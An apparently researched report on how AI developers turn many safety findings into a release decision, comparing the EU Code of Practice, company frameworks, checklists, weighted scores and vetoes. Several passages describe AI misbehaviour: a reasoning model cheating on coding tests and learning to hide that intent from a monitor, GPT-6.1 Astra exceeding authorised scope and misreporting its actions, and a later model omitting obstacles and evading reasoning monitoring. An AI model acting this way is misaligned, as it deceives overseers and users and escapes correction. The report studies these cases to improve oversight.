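The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Commitment 4 of its safety and security chapter covers how developers decide whether to accept risk. A developer must define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk it has identified, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may use other criteria for some risks outside the Code's own list. It must then explain how it will use the tiers or other criteria to judge whether each risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.

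The developer has to include a safety margin. The margin should allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and for people getting round the safeguards. The Code gives no numbers for the margin and requires only that it be appropriate for the risk.

Under Commitment 4, the developer judges whether "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. It may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if they are. Otherwise, it must first take measures to make the risks acceptable and then assess them again. These measures can include adding safeguards, withholding or restricting the model, or withdrawing it from the market.

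The two verdicts can differ. Suppose a model poses four independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing severe harm in a year, and the developer's limit for any single risk is 2%. Each risk is acceptable on its own, but the chance of at least one severe harm that year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, which would exceed an overall limit of 3%. If instead one risk exceeds its limit but the total is acceptable, the wording still seems to rule out release, because each risk must also be acceptable.

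The Code leaves the developer to work out how the separate risks produce the overall risk. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category, adds safety margins and writes a justification for accepting the model's risks. The justification must include the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees this for the EU. The public document gives no method for reaching an overall verdict.

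OpenAI's public framework also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring its products after release. OpenAI may be right, but the omission seems to conflict with Commitment 4 of the Code, which requires tiers for four specified risks, including manipulation. The public framework is only a summary, so OpenAI may have defined these tiers elsewhere.

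### The rules compared

| Rules | Fixed thresholds | Room for judgement | Rule for combining risks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Preset scores that suggest a High or Critical capability | Advisory group weighs all the evidence | None across categories | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers for three of four risk categories | Safety margins and "holistic judgment" | None stated | As in the Preparedness Framework; Irish board oversees for the EU |
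| Anthropic, Risk Report of February 2026 | Described capabilities for some threats | Ratings in words | Cost-benefit test without a formula | Board and trust must approve if the case relies on marginal risk |
| Google DeepMind, framework of September 2025 | Alert thresholds and capability levels | Whether each safety case is adequate | Every level reached needs an adequate case | Internal governance body |
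| EU Code, Commitment 4 | Tiers that the developer defines | Size of the margin and choice of criteria | Overall verdict required, method left open | The developer |

The differences matter for the hypothetical model whose merged register scored "cannot rule out the threshold" at 60 and exceeding its authorised scope at 40. Suppose the threshold is High capability in cybersecurity, the only category that triggers OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI treated the model as having crossed it, the scope finding would count in the decision, though good monitoring might still be enough for approval. If the threshold were in biology, the scope finding might play no part in the decision under OpenAI's framework.

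Anthropic would treat the fault as evidence about sabotage. It might raise its sabotage risk rating and still find that the benefits outweighed the risk. Under Commitment 4, the developer would have to decide whether the fault made loss of control an unacceptable risk, regardless of the other ten items. But the developer would have defined the risk tiers itself, so one with lenient tiers could release a model that a stricter developer would hold back.

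### How independent graders scored the rules

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their 65 criteria came from risk management in safety-critical industries and were grouped into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice among the twelve for every criterion would have scored only 52%.

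Almost all the companies had failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate. A company needs a numerical limit on the total chance of severe harm to check whether its separate risks add up to more than it will accept. Ratings such as "low" and "very low" don't provide that limit. The researchers also found that most companies didn't specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and lacked a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

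The scores measure what a company commits to in its documents, which may differ from what it does. Anthropic's score is also more out of date than OpenAI's, because Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the researchers graded, while OpenAI was still applying version 2 of its framework when it rated Astra in September 2026.

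## What does checking the items one by one achieve, and what does it miss?

The simplest way to turn many findings into one decision is a strict checklist. The developer sets a pass mark for each item in advance and releases the model only if every item passes. Google DeepMind's requirement for a separate safety case at each capability level is the closest published rule to this.

If the developer set a pass mark of 80 for every item, the hypothetical model with 11 merged items would fail. The nine items at 95 pass, but the unresolved capability threshold (60) and the habit of exceeding authorised scope (40) do not. The average of 86.8 does not affect the result. The developer must resolve the capability question and fix the scope problem. Otherwise it needs a waiver, which is a recorded decision to proceed although a requirement is not met.

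### What a strict rule does well

A strict checklist needs no common scale, because the final decision uses only whether each item passed or failed. The biology team can measure its item in test scores and the security team can measure its own in minutes. Duplicate entries also do little harm, because one failure blocks the release just as two would.

The rule also forces the developer to have a result for every item, whereas a missing finding can drop out of an average. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a readiness index under which an AI agent cannot be approved for release while any required area lacks evidence. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software implements the index, so outsiders should check the claim that the index predicts failures, but the rule on missing evidence makes sense whether or not it does.

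A checklist also records how the team checked the model. If a released model causes harm, an investigator can look up which item should have caught the fault, which test the team ran and who accepted the result. That is much harder when the only record is a general conclusion that the model seemed safe enough.

The remaining merit is that the decision is harder to sway. People who have spent months on a model can usually find good reasons to release it, such as a rival's launch or the benefits to customers. Under a strict rule, none of these can turn a failed item into a pass. But the developer has to set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, or people will argue about the marks instead. The rule also gives teams a reason to keep the list short, since a new item can block a release but never help it.

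### How false alarms add up

A test can fail a safe model by chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run, graders make mistakes, and a developer can run only a limited number of trials. Suppose a list has 20 checks, each of which wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. A safe model would pass all 20 about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) and fail at least one about 64% of the time. With 40 checks, it would fail at least one about 87% of the time.

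For the hypothetical model's 11 items, the same error rate would give a safe model a 43% chance of at least one failure and a 10% chance of two or more. Two failures are therefore suspicious but not conclusive on the numbers alone. But staff saw the model exceed its scope during ordinary work, so an unlucky test run can't explain that failure.

Errors are often correlated, which lowers the false-alarm rate. If all 20 checks always erred together, a safe model would fail only 5% of the time. If the checks formed four independent groups of five, and those within each group always erred together, it would fail about 19% of the time. A developer can't work out the list's false-alarm rate from its length, but could estimate it by running the whole list on older models with a long record of safe use.

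A developer may loosen every check to reduce false alarms, but the checks will then miss more faults. For 20 independent checks to have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, each can wrongly fail a safe model only about 0.26% of the time. Suppose that a model's scores on repeated runs of a test follow a bell curve around its true score, and that a fault lowers the true score by three standard deviations (the usual measure of scatter). A model with this fault passes the test about 9% of the time with the original pass mark and 42% of the time with the looser one.

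Retesting only the failed items can correct false failures, but it leaves false passes undetected. It usually requires only one or two extra tests for a safe model, which fails one of 20 checks on average. The table compares the options under the assumptions above.

| Procedure for 20 independent checks | Safe model fails the list | Faulty item passes |
|---|---|---|
| Test each item once | 64% | 9% |
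| Test once with a looser pass mark | 5% | 42% |
| Retest failures once and accept a pass | 5% | 17% |
| Test every item twice and average, with a looser mark | 5% | 7% |

Allowing one retest is a better trade-off than loosening the pass mark, but the number of attempts needs a limit. The faulty item passes 37% of the time when it gets up to five tries, and a team that keeps trying will eventually get its pass. Retests also make repairs look more effective than they are, because an item that failed partly through bad luck will tend to score better next time, even if the engineers have changed nothing.

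The developer can remedy this by deciding how many retests to run before testing begins and counting every run, including failures. Retesting a random sample of the passes would also give the developer some idea of how many faults it has missed. After a repair, the developer should rerun the whole list, because training that fixes one behaviour can disturb another.

Testing everything twice takes 40 tests but reduces both kinds of error. However, more runs help only with random error and can't correct for a model that recognises the test.

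### What happened when surgeons used checklists

The best field evidence on checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, including checking the patient's identity and counting the sponges and needles. The surgical team confirms the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The list mostly reminds the team to take steps they already know they should take. Studies of it are therefore better evidence of whether a list gets known steps done than of whether "every item passes" is a good rule for accepting a risk.

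*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) followed 3,733 patients before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist, and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The study had no control group, so something else could have caused part of the improvement. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study, although having an observer in the room made no difference to the results. The researchers tracked six safety measures. At one hospital, about 94% of patients received all six both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. If the checklist caused that fall, it must have done so other than by increasing the use of those measures, perhaps by getting the team to talk. Haynes and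 colleagues thought the improvement probably had several causes, including team briefings and better timing of antibiotics.

Ontario provided a much larger test when its health ministry made hospitals report publicly on their use of checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 procedures before adoption with 106,370 afterwards, at 101 hospitals. The death rate, adjusted for differences between patients, fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The checklist may still have helped, since the data fit anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, but they don't fit a halving of deaths like the one in 2009.

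In an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, the surgeon and safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that true compliance with the checklist in Ontario's hospitals must have been far below the reported 98%, because whoever fills in the form will tick every box if the hospital requires it. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of other hospitals, makes this plausible. Teams started the checklist in over 90% of cases, but observed completion rates varied widely, and teams completed the final phase less than half the time.

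Leape also blamed a lack of training and support. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he contrasted Ontario with a successful infection-control project in Michigan, where hospitals spent five months on training and preparation before they began. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals told the researchers that they had used a special programme to introduce the checklist, though the quality of those programmes is unknown.

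According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, Atul Gawande, who helped lead the 2009 study, also suggested that the Ontario study might have included too few operations, that the cases might not have been complex enough, and that three months was too short. His point about complexity has some merit, because 61% of the Ontario procedures were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the 2009 study. But deaths didn't fall significantly among patients who stayed in hospital either, and longer study periods gave similar results.

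Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, suspected that early studies had exaggerated the checklist's benefit. They noted that the claimed effect was larger than the combined effect of the checklist's parts, many of which were already standard practice. They also described a bias in studies that count only patients with a completed checklist. Staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, so these studies leave the patients most likely to die out of the group measured after its introduction.

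Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues have since answered part of this criticism with a randomised trial, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They randomised the order in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist. The complication rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where staff used all three parts. It still fell by 7.5 percentage points when the analysis included the 820 operations where the checklist was incomplete or unused. The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant.

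The wider evidence is favourable but weak. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but they relied mostly on observational studies, and confidence in their results was "critically low". The checklist probably prevents some complications when teams carry it out properly, and the 2009 figures probably overstate how much a typical hospital would gain. An AI developer whose teams report their own passes as a launch date approaches is more like Ontario than Norway.

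### How an unsafe model can pass

Surgeons know most of what can go wrong in a routine operation, but developers know much less about a new model, so their lists are more likely to omit something important. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on the prompt, the tools and the other software around them. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Lists can also omit ordinary faults. When OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, its release checks included no specific test for flattery.

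A developer can extend a checklist by adding an item after each incident, borrowing others from published catalogues of AI harms, and paying outside testers to look for faults that nobody has listed. This should help, but it can't show that the list is complete. An item such as "outside testers have searched for new faults" would pass whether the testers had searched for two days or three months, so it should specify how long they had, what access they got and which version they tested.

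A monitoring item can also pass in form only, if the software is switched on but nobody reads its alerts. Going by Leape's complaint about Ontario, the remedy is for somebody to watch the work being done. A developer could word the item to state a result, such as "staff answered a planted alert within 30 minutes", and have someone outside the team repeat a sample of the checks. This is slower than collecting signatures, so it makes sense to start with the items whose failure would do the most harm.

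A subtler problem arises when a developer trains a model on the same indicator it uses to judge the model. Training may change the behaviour the indicator is supposed to measure, or only the indicator. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, documents an example. The reasoning model in the study, which wrote out its thinking before it acted, sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making the program quit before all the tests had run. It often stated this plan in its reasoning, where a second model could spot it.

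The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With too much, it learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate. On a checklist, an item such as "monitor finds little evidence of cheating" would have moved towards a pass even though much of the cheating continued. The developer would also have lost its best way of noticing the cheating.

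Baker and colleagues recommended against training hard on the written reasoning, even if that means accepting a less capable or less well-behaved model for now. More generally, a developer can keep some tests out of training and reserve them for judging the finished model. But if the team tries ten versions of a model and picks the one that does best on a reserved test, it has started to optimise for that test and will need a new one.

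The same caution applies to the hypothetical model's fault on scope. If the developer trains the model on the scope test until its score rises from 40 to 85, the item passes, but the score is now weak evidence that the fault is fixed. A fall in unauthorised actions during the staff's ordinary work would be more convincing, provided the developer hadn't trained the model on records of that work.

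## Which findings should stop a release whatever the rest show?

A compensatory rule is the opposite of a strict checklist. The developer scores every item, gives each one a weight, and releases the model if the weighted average reaches a pass mark.

With equal weights and a pass mark of 85, the hypothetical model passes with an average of 86.8, despite scoring 40 for exceeding its authorised scope. It would still pass if its scope score fell to 20. It could pass even with a scope score of 0 if the developer added two more easy items, each scored at 95.

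The result also depends on the weights. If scope counted 1.5 times as much as each of the other items, the average would drop to 84.8 and the model would fail. The developer has no evidence that 1.5 is a better weight than 1, so whoever sets the weights may in effect decide whether the model is released.

Weighted averages assume that points on different items are interchangeable. With equal weights, a gain of 5 points on each of nine items makes up for a loss of 45 points on another. Averaging might be a fair way to choose a phone, because a better camera can compensate the same buyer for a weaker battery. But a small improvement in blocking dangerous biology questions does not help a user whose files the model has deleted.

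### Risk matrices and risk trade-offs

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Assessors place each risk in a cell, which determines its rating. The EU Code of Practice accepts this format, and Ziosi and colleagues quote its example of an "unlikely" probability paired with a "high" impact. A matrix is easy to fill in without precise figures, but its ratings can be badly wrong.

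A risk matrix can give a higher score to the risk with the lower expected toll. For example, a matrix might score likelihood as 1 (below 1%), 2 (1% to 10%) or 3 (above 10%), score severity as 1 (fewer than 10 deaths), 2 (10 to 1,000) or 3 (more than 1,000), and multiply the two numbers. A 0.5% chance of 100,000 deaths then scores 3, with an expected toll of 500 deaths, while a 20% chance of 100 deaths scores 6, with an expected toll of 20. Very different risks can also share a cell. A 2% chance of 20 deaths and a 9% chance of 900 deaths both score 4, but their expected tolls differ by a factor of about 200.

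The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out both problems mathematically in 2008. He showed that risk matrices do worst when severe risks are rare and mild ones are common, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many frontier AI risks fit this pattern, since models often make small mistakes and might, very rarely, contribute to a catastrophe. A matrix can still help a developer decide what to investigate first, but it is a poor basis for accepting a risk.

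The principle of "globally at least equivalent" avoids arbitrary ratings by comparing the risk a company adds with the risk it removes. Suppose a new model raises the yearly chance of a major data theft by one route from 1.0% to 1.4%, and lowers it by another route from 1.0% to 0.5%. The trade is sound if the thefts would be equally harmful, the estimates are accurate enough to detect a net reduction of 0.1 percentage points, and the old level of risk was acceptable.

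### What a showstopper adds

A showstopper is a finding that blocks release however good the other findings are. On a strict checklist every item is a showstopper, but a developer can limit showstoppers to a few findings and weigh the rest against one another. This reduces false alarms. If each test independently fails a safe model 5% of the time, three showstopper tests would block it about 14% of the time, compared with 64% with 20 such tests.

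Other industries already combine vetoes with weighing. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method called ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", which sorts risks into those that nothing can justify, those that a company should reduce where practicable, and those low enough to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the figures that Britain's nuclear regulator uses. A plant that exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, however valuable its electricity, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator can weigh the cost of further precautions.

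Frontier developers can't simply adopt such a number, because they have no reliable way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from a new model. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk limits, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds while also considering the risk limits. A fixed limit makes it harder for people to talk themselves into accepting more risk, but it also gives them a reason to produce a low risk estimate.

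### Hard blocks in a readiness score

Bousetouane combines a score with showstoppers, which are findings that block a release whatever the score. The score is based on four marks from 0 to 100, for an AI agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its evidence of compliance, and the company's control over it. It is the geometric mean of these marks (the fourth root of their product), so one low mark reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. In the paper's experiment, an agent is "ready" if it scores at least 85, "ready with caveats" if it scores at least 65 but less than 85, and "not ready" if it scores below 65.

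A "hard block" labels the agent "blocked" and caps its score at 64. Its triggers include a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach in tool use, a lack of required compliance evidence, and a model too weak for a high-risk job.

The cap is necessary because the geometric mean still lets high scores offset a low one. For the hypothetical model's 11 items, the mean is 84.2, just short of "ready". If the scope score fell to 3, the model would still be "ready with caveats". If the developer classed exceeding authorised scope as a breach in the use of tools, the hard block would stop the release whatever the average.

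Bousetouane tested the index on 12 agents in healthcare and finance, which used three models of different strengths and had either weak or strong instructions and controls. Each agent's score came from 25 test turns, and a separate set of 10 turns determined whether it failed. Eight agents failed. When a failing agent was compared with a passing one, the failing agent scored lower about 98% of the time, counting a tie as half.

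The index as a whole ranked these agents well, but the experiment gives almost no evidence for the hard blocks. All six agents with a hard block scored below 57 without the cap, so it changed none of the scores. Bousetouane reports a slightly worse ranking without the cap, 0.97 instead of 0.98, but the cap can't have caused that difference if it changed no scores.

The other two failing agents matter more for showstoppers. Both used the weakest model with strong instructions and controls. They scored 70 and 80 and had no hard block, so the index rated them "ready with caveats". In a larger test of 10,000 turns designed to provoke mistakes, agents of this type went wrong 52% of the time. Insufficient capability is on the list of hard blocks, but neither agent was blocked for it. It is unclear how far these results apply to frontier models, because the agents ran on three of Meta's Llama models,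 which were far from the frontier in 2026. The same software also set the tests and graded them.

### Choosing the showstoppers

Four criteria can help a developer decide which findings should stop a release on their own: how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether a safeguard would contain it, and whether the indicator is reliable enough to justify that decision.

Stopping releases on severity alone would block too many of them. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Terra on sale in October even though the model had reached the higher of the company's two cyber thresholds. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI treats such a capability as a reason for strong safeguards, and Terra has the same ones as GPT-6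 Astra. If the capability alone were enough to stop a release, OpenAI couldn't sell Terra to anyone, even for harmless work such as reading invoices.

It matters whether a mistake can be reversed, because that determines whether the developer can learn from it. OpenAI could withdraw its overly flattering update to GPT-4o, although it couldn't undo any harm users had already suffered. But once somebody has copied instructions for a weapon, the developer has no way to take them back.

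For containment, the developer has to ask what protection would remain if one safeguard failed. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November, SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, tested whether the model would help someone evade screening (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version rarely refused when the external classifiers were switched off, although every version refused with all the production safeguards on. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

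The early result didn't need to stop the product's release, because the outer safeguard, the classifiers, held. It would have needed to if the classifiers had failed too, or if OpenAI had planned to offer the model without them. It also meant the product relied on a single layer of protection, which is a good reason to repair the other layer before release.

A test that can stop a release needs to be more reliable when the harm it guards against is smaller. Suppose 1 in 100 candidate models has a certain fault, and a test catches it 90% of the time but also wrongly fails 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 candidates, the test would stop 9 faulty models and about 50 sound ones. Letting it stop releases is still worthwhile if releasing a faulty model would do more than about five and a half times as much harm as holding back a sound one. That is clearly true of a fault that could help someone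 start a pandemic, but not of an irritating tone.

When a model can recognise tests, a failure is usually still good evidence of a problem, because the model misbehaved even though it probably knew it was being watched. A pass is weaker evidence, since the model may behave differently when it isn't being watched. Finding nothing serious enough to stop a release therefore doesn't establish that the model is safe.

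The table applies the criteria to five possible findings.

| Finding | Harm | Containment | Indicator | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers repeatedly get past every safeguard and obtain help with a pandemic pathogen | Severe, irreversible | None left | Strong, since others can repeat the attack | Showstopper |
| The model could give such help, but its safeguards hold | Severe, irreversible | Good while the safeguards work | Fairly strong | Reason to require safeguards |
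| The model exceeds its scope and misreports what it did | Depends on its access | Weak, since users can't correct what they don't know about | Strong if staff saw it in ordinary work | Showstopper for agents with access to accounts or outside systems |
| The model gives up on difficult tasks | Usually mild | Users can take over | Strong | Weigh against other findings |
| The model recognises tests more often | Indirect | Unknown | Moderate | Reason to trust other passes less |

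Whether a finding should stop a release can therefore depend on how the developer plans to release the model. The hypothetical model's failure to stay within scope might be tolerable in a chat service with no tools, where the model can do little without the user. In an agent with access to email and company files, it should stop the release unless the developer can show that its controls block unauthorised actions before they do damage.

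### Margins and the "cannot rule out" rule

A veto or a requirement for stronger safeguards often depends on a threshold, so the size of the safety margin matters. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80 on a test of some dangerous skill, and repeated runs scatter around a model's true level with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer acts only on scores of 80 or above, it will miss a model exactly at the threshold half the time. If it acts on scores of 70 or above, it will miss that model only about 2% of the time, but it will also act half the time on a model whose true level is 70.

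The margin has to cover weak prompting as well as random scatter. If better prompts would have raised the scores by 8 points, a model with a true level of 80 will score about 72. A developer who acts at 70 would then miss this model about a third of the time. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave safety margins out of their thresholds, even though the EU Code requires them.

The "cannot rule out" rule, which Anthropic applied to Mythos 5.1, goes further. It treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless there is good evidence that it hasn't. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, and it doesn't require a precise score.

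According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers have used thresholds as tripwires that stop release or development, while others have used them to trigger successively stricter safeguards. A "cannot rule out" rule works well for triggering safeguards, because an unnecessary safeguard usually does limited harm. It is harder to use as a tripwire, because no amount of testing can prove that a model lacks an ability, and a developer that took the rule literally might never release anything.

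For the hypothetical model, the developer could treat the item at 60 as if the model had crossed the threshold, then apply and test the safeguards for that level. The developer would then stop the release if those safeguards failed, but not merely because the model's capability was in doubt.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal first reported the delay, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* notes that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

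Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its actions. It could continue a task without asking the user for permission. In some cases it turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

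A model that exceeds its instructions and gives a false account of what it did is more dangerous than a model with only one of these faults. If the model admits what it did, the user can often limit the damage, but a false account removes one of the main ways the user could find out.

Saachi Jain of OpenAI weighed these faults against the model's greater persistence. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes her as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

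The remark about a bar suggests a fixed requirement, but the one about a trade-off suggests that OpenAI weighed the findings. The High and Critical levels in its Preparedness Framework concern dangerous capabilities, and neither level covers exceeding authorised scope. Either OpenAI had a separate internal requirement or its leaders judged the regression bad enough on its own. Either way, a gain in usefulness did not make up for two faults in behaviour.

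OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its Sol model in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 Astra but still better behaved than some older models. A rule against any regression from the previous model gets stricter each time a model improves. This helps prevent a gradual decline, but it can also block a model that would have passed a year earlier.

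Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. OpenAI was dropping this version but keeping its base model, which may explain why some outlets called the decision a cancellation and others a delay.

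In October, OpenAI released the smaller and cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI says the model is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations and what kept it from finishing a task. GPT-6.1 Astra failed a different comparison, so this claim doesn't establish that GPT-6.1 Terra behaves as well as GPT-6 Astra. Still, OpenAI released a model with Critical cyber capability a few weeks after it had stopped another model's release because of its behaviour.

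GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. By then, OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems with their internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, shows that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

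Leaving out an obstacle is different from misstating an action, but both can make a user think a job went better than it did. If inaccurate reporting was enough to stop a release in September, OpenAI needed a reason to accept a related regression in November. The new fault may have been milder, or the September decision may have depended mainly on scope. If OpenAI had published a pass mark for each evaluation, outsiders could have told which explanation was right.

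Most of the researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the September decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it odd that anyone would debate holding it back. He also warned that groups of agents could amplify a failure to respect boundaries, but acknowledged that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. The brake comparison fits best for agents that can act on accounts and outside services, because one wrong action can harm someone who never chose to use the model.

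Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford was pleased that a company would stop a release when its tests fell short, but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He added that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause. This concern applies to OpenAI's plan to reward the correct behaviour, and to any other training on an indicator. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision one small step and argued for clear, government-led regulation.

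### How a veto loses its force

Few developers openly abolish a veto. More often they grant an exception, redefine the finding or add a condition.

A waiver is sometimes justified, for example when a test is broken or a safeguard has made the original requirement unnecessary. But repeated waivers are risky, because each one that passes without a disaster makes the next easier to grant. NASA repeatedly waived a launch constraint on the space shuttle's booster seals before the loss of Challenger in 1986. If a fault causes a serious accident in 1 release out of 20, six releases in a row will still go well about 74% of the time, so six successes are weak evidence that the fault is harmless.

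A waiver for a showstopper should be much harder to get than one for an ordinary item. The developer can require that a named person sign it and that it state which evidence changed, cover only one model and one set of users, and expire on a set date. A rival's launch date shouldn't count as evidence. If the developer grants several waivers for the same requirement, it should either admit that the requirement is no longer a showstopper or stop granting them.

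Rewriting a threshold can have the same effect as a waiver without leaving a record of an exception. Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds, since they learn more about threats and find that some tests are uninformative. A rigid rule based on a bad test would stop safe models and miss dangerous ones. But the timing matters. OpenAI described its safeguards for the Critical cyber level only when it already had a model at that level.

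OpenAI has started earlier in biology. The system card that thezvi quotes describes preparations for a model crossing the Critical threshold, including detailed analysis of four representative scenarios. Writing the requirements before a model reaches the threshold makes it harder to fit them to the model. If a developer has to change a threshold later, it could report the model's result under both the old and new versions, so readers can see whether the change turned a failure into a pass.

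Some rules depend on what competitors do, such as the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a rival releases a less protected model. The argument is that holding back has less benefit when people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The clause's conditions rule out a race to the bottom, but the least careful developer could still pull the standard down to just above its own. A rival's release also doesn't excuse a fault such as exceeding authorised scope, because each new agent with that fault can do its own damage.

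Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would be less able to do safety research.

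This argument has some merit, because one company's pause can't remove the danger from its rivals' models. However, the condition also weakens the pledge in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners. Every developer in such a race could make the same argument, and then none would stop. Barez argues that voluntary decisions in general shouldn't depend only on the company's own process, and Newman-Griffis wants governments to set enforceable limits. Rules that bind all developers would remove much of the competitive reason for abandoning a pause.

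OpenAI held back its new flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, on the day Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is a partial counterexample to the claim that competition makes stopping a release impractical. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it had a replacement for the cancelled model within about seven weeks. A developer would face much more pressure to override the veto if the fault took a year to repair.

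## When is an overall judgement better than a fixed rule?

A developer that treats only a few kinds of finding as showstoppers still has to weigh the rest. It can use a formula, such as a weighted average, or ask experienced people to look at everything and decide, as OpenAI does with its "holistic judgment". Psychologists have compared these two methods since the 1950s, and formulas have usually done at least as well as experts. But most of their studies concern predictions that people make many times and can later check, unlike the decision to release a frontier model.

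### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with mechanical ones, on questions such as whether a student would do well or a prisoner would break parole. A prediction is mechanical if anyone who applies the same rule to the same data gets the same answer. In all but one of the studies, the mechanical predictions were about as accurate as the experts' or more accurate.

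William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. It was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. Experienced experts did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, perhaps because they gave too much weight to a vivid personal impression. A transcript in which the model lies to a user could have a similar effect on a release meeting.

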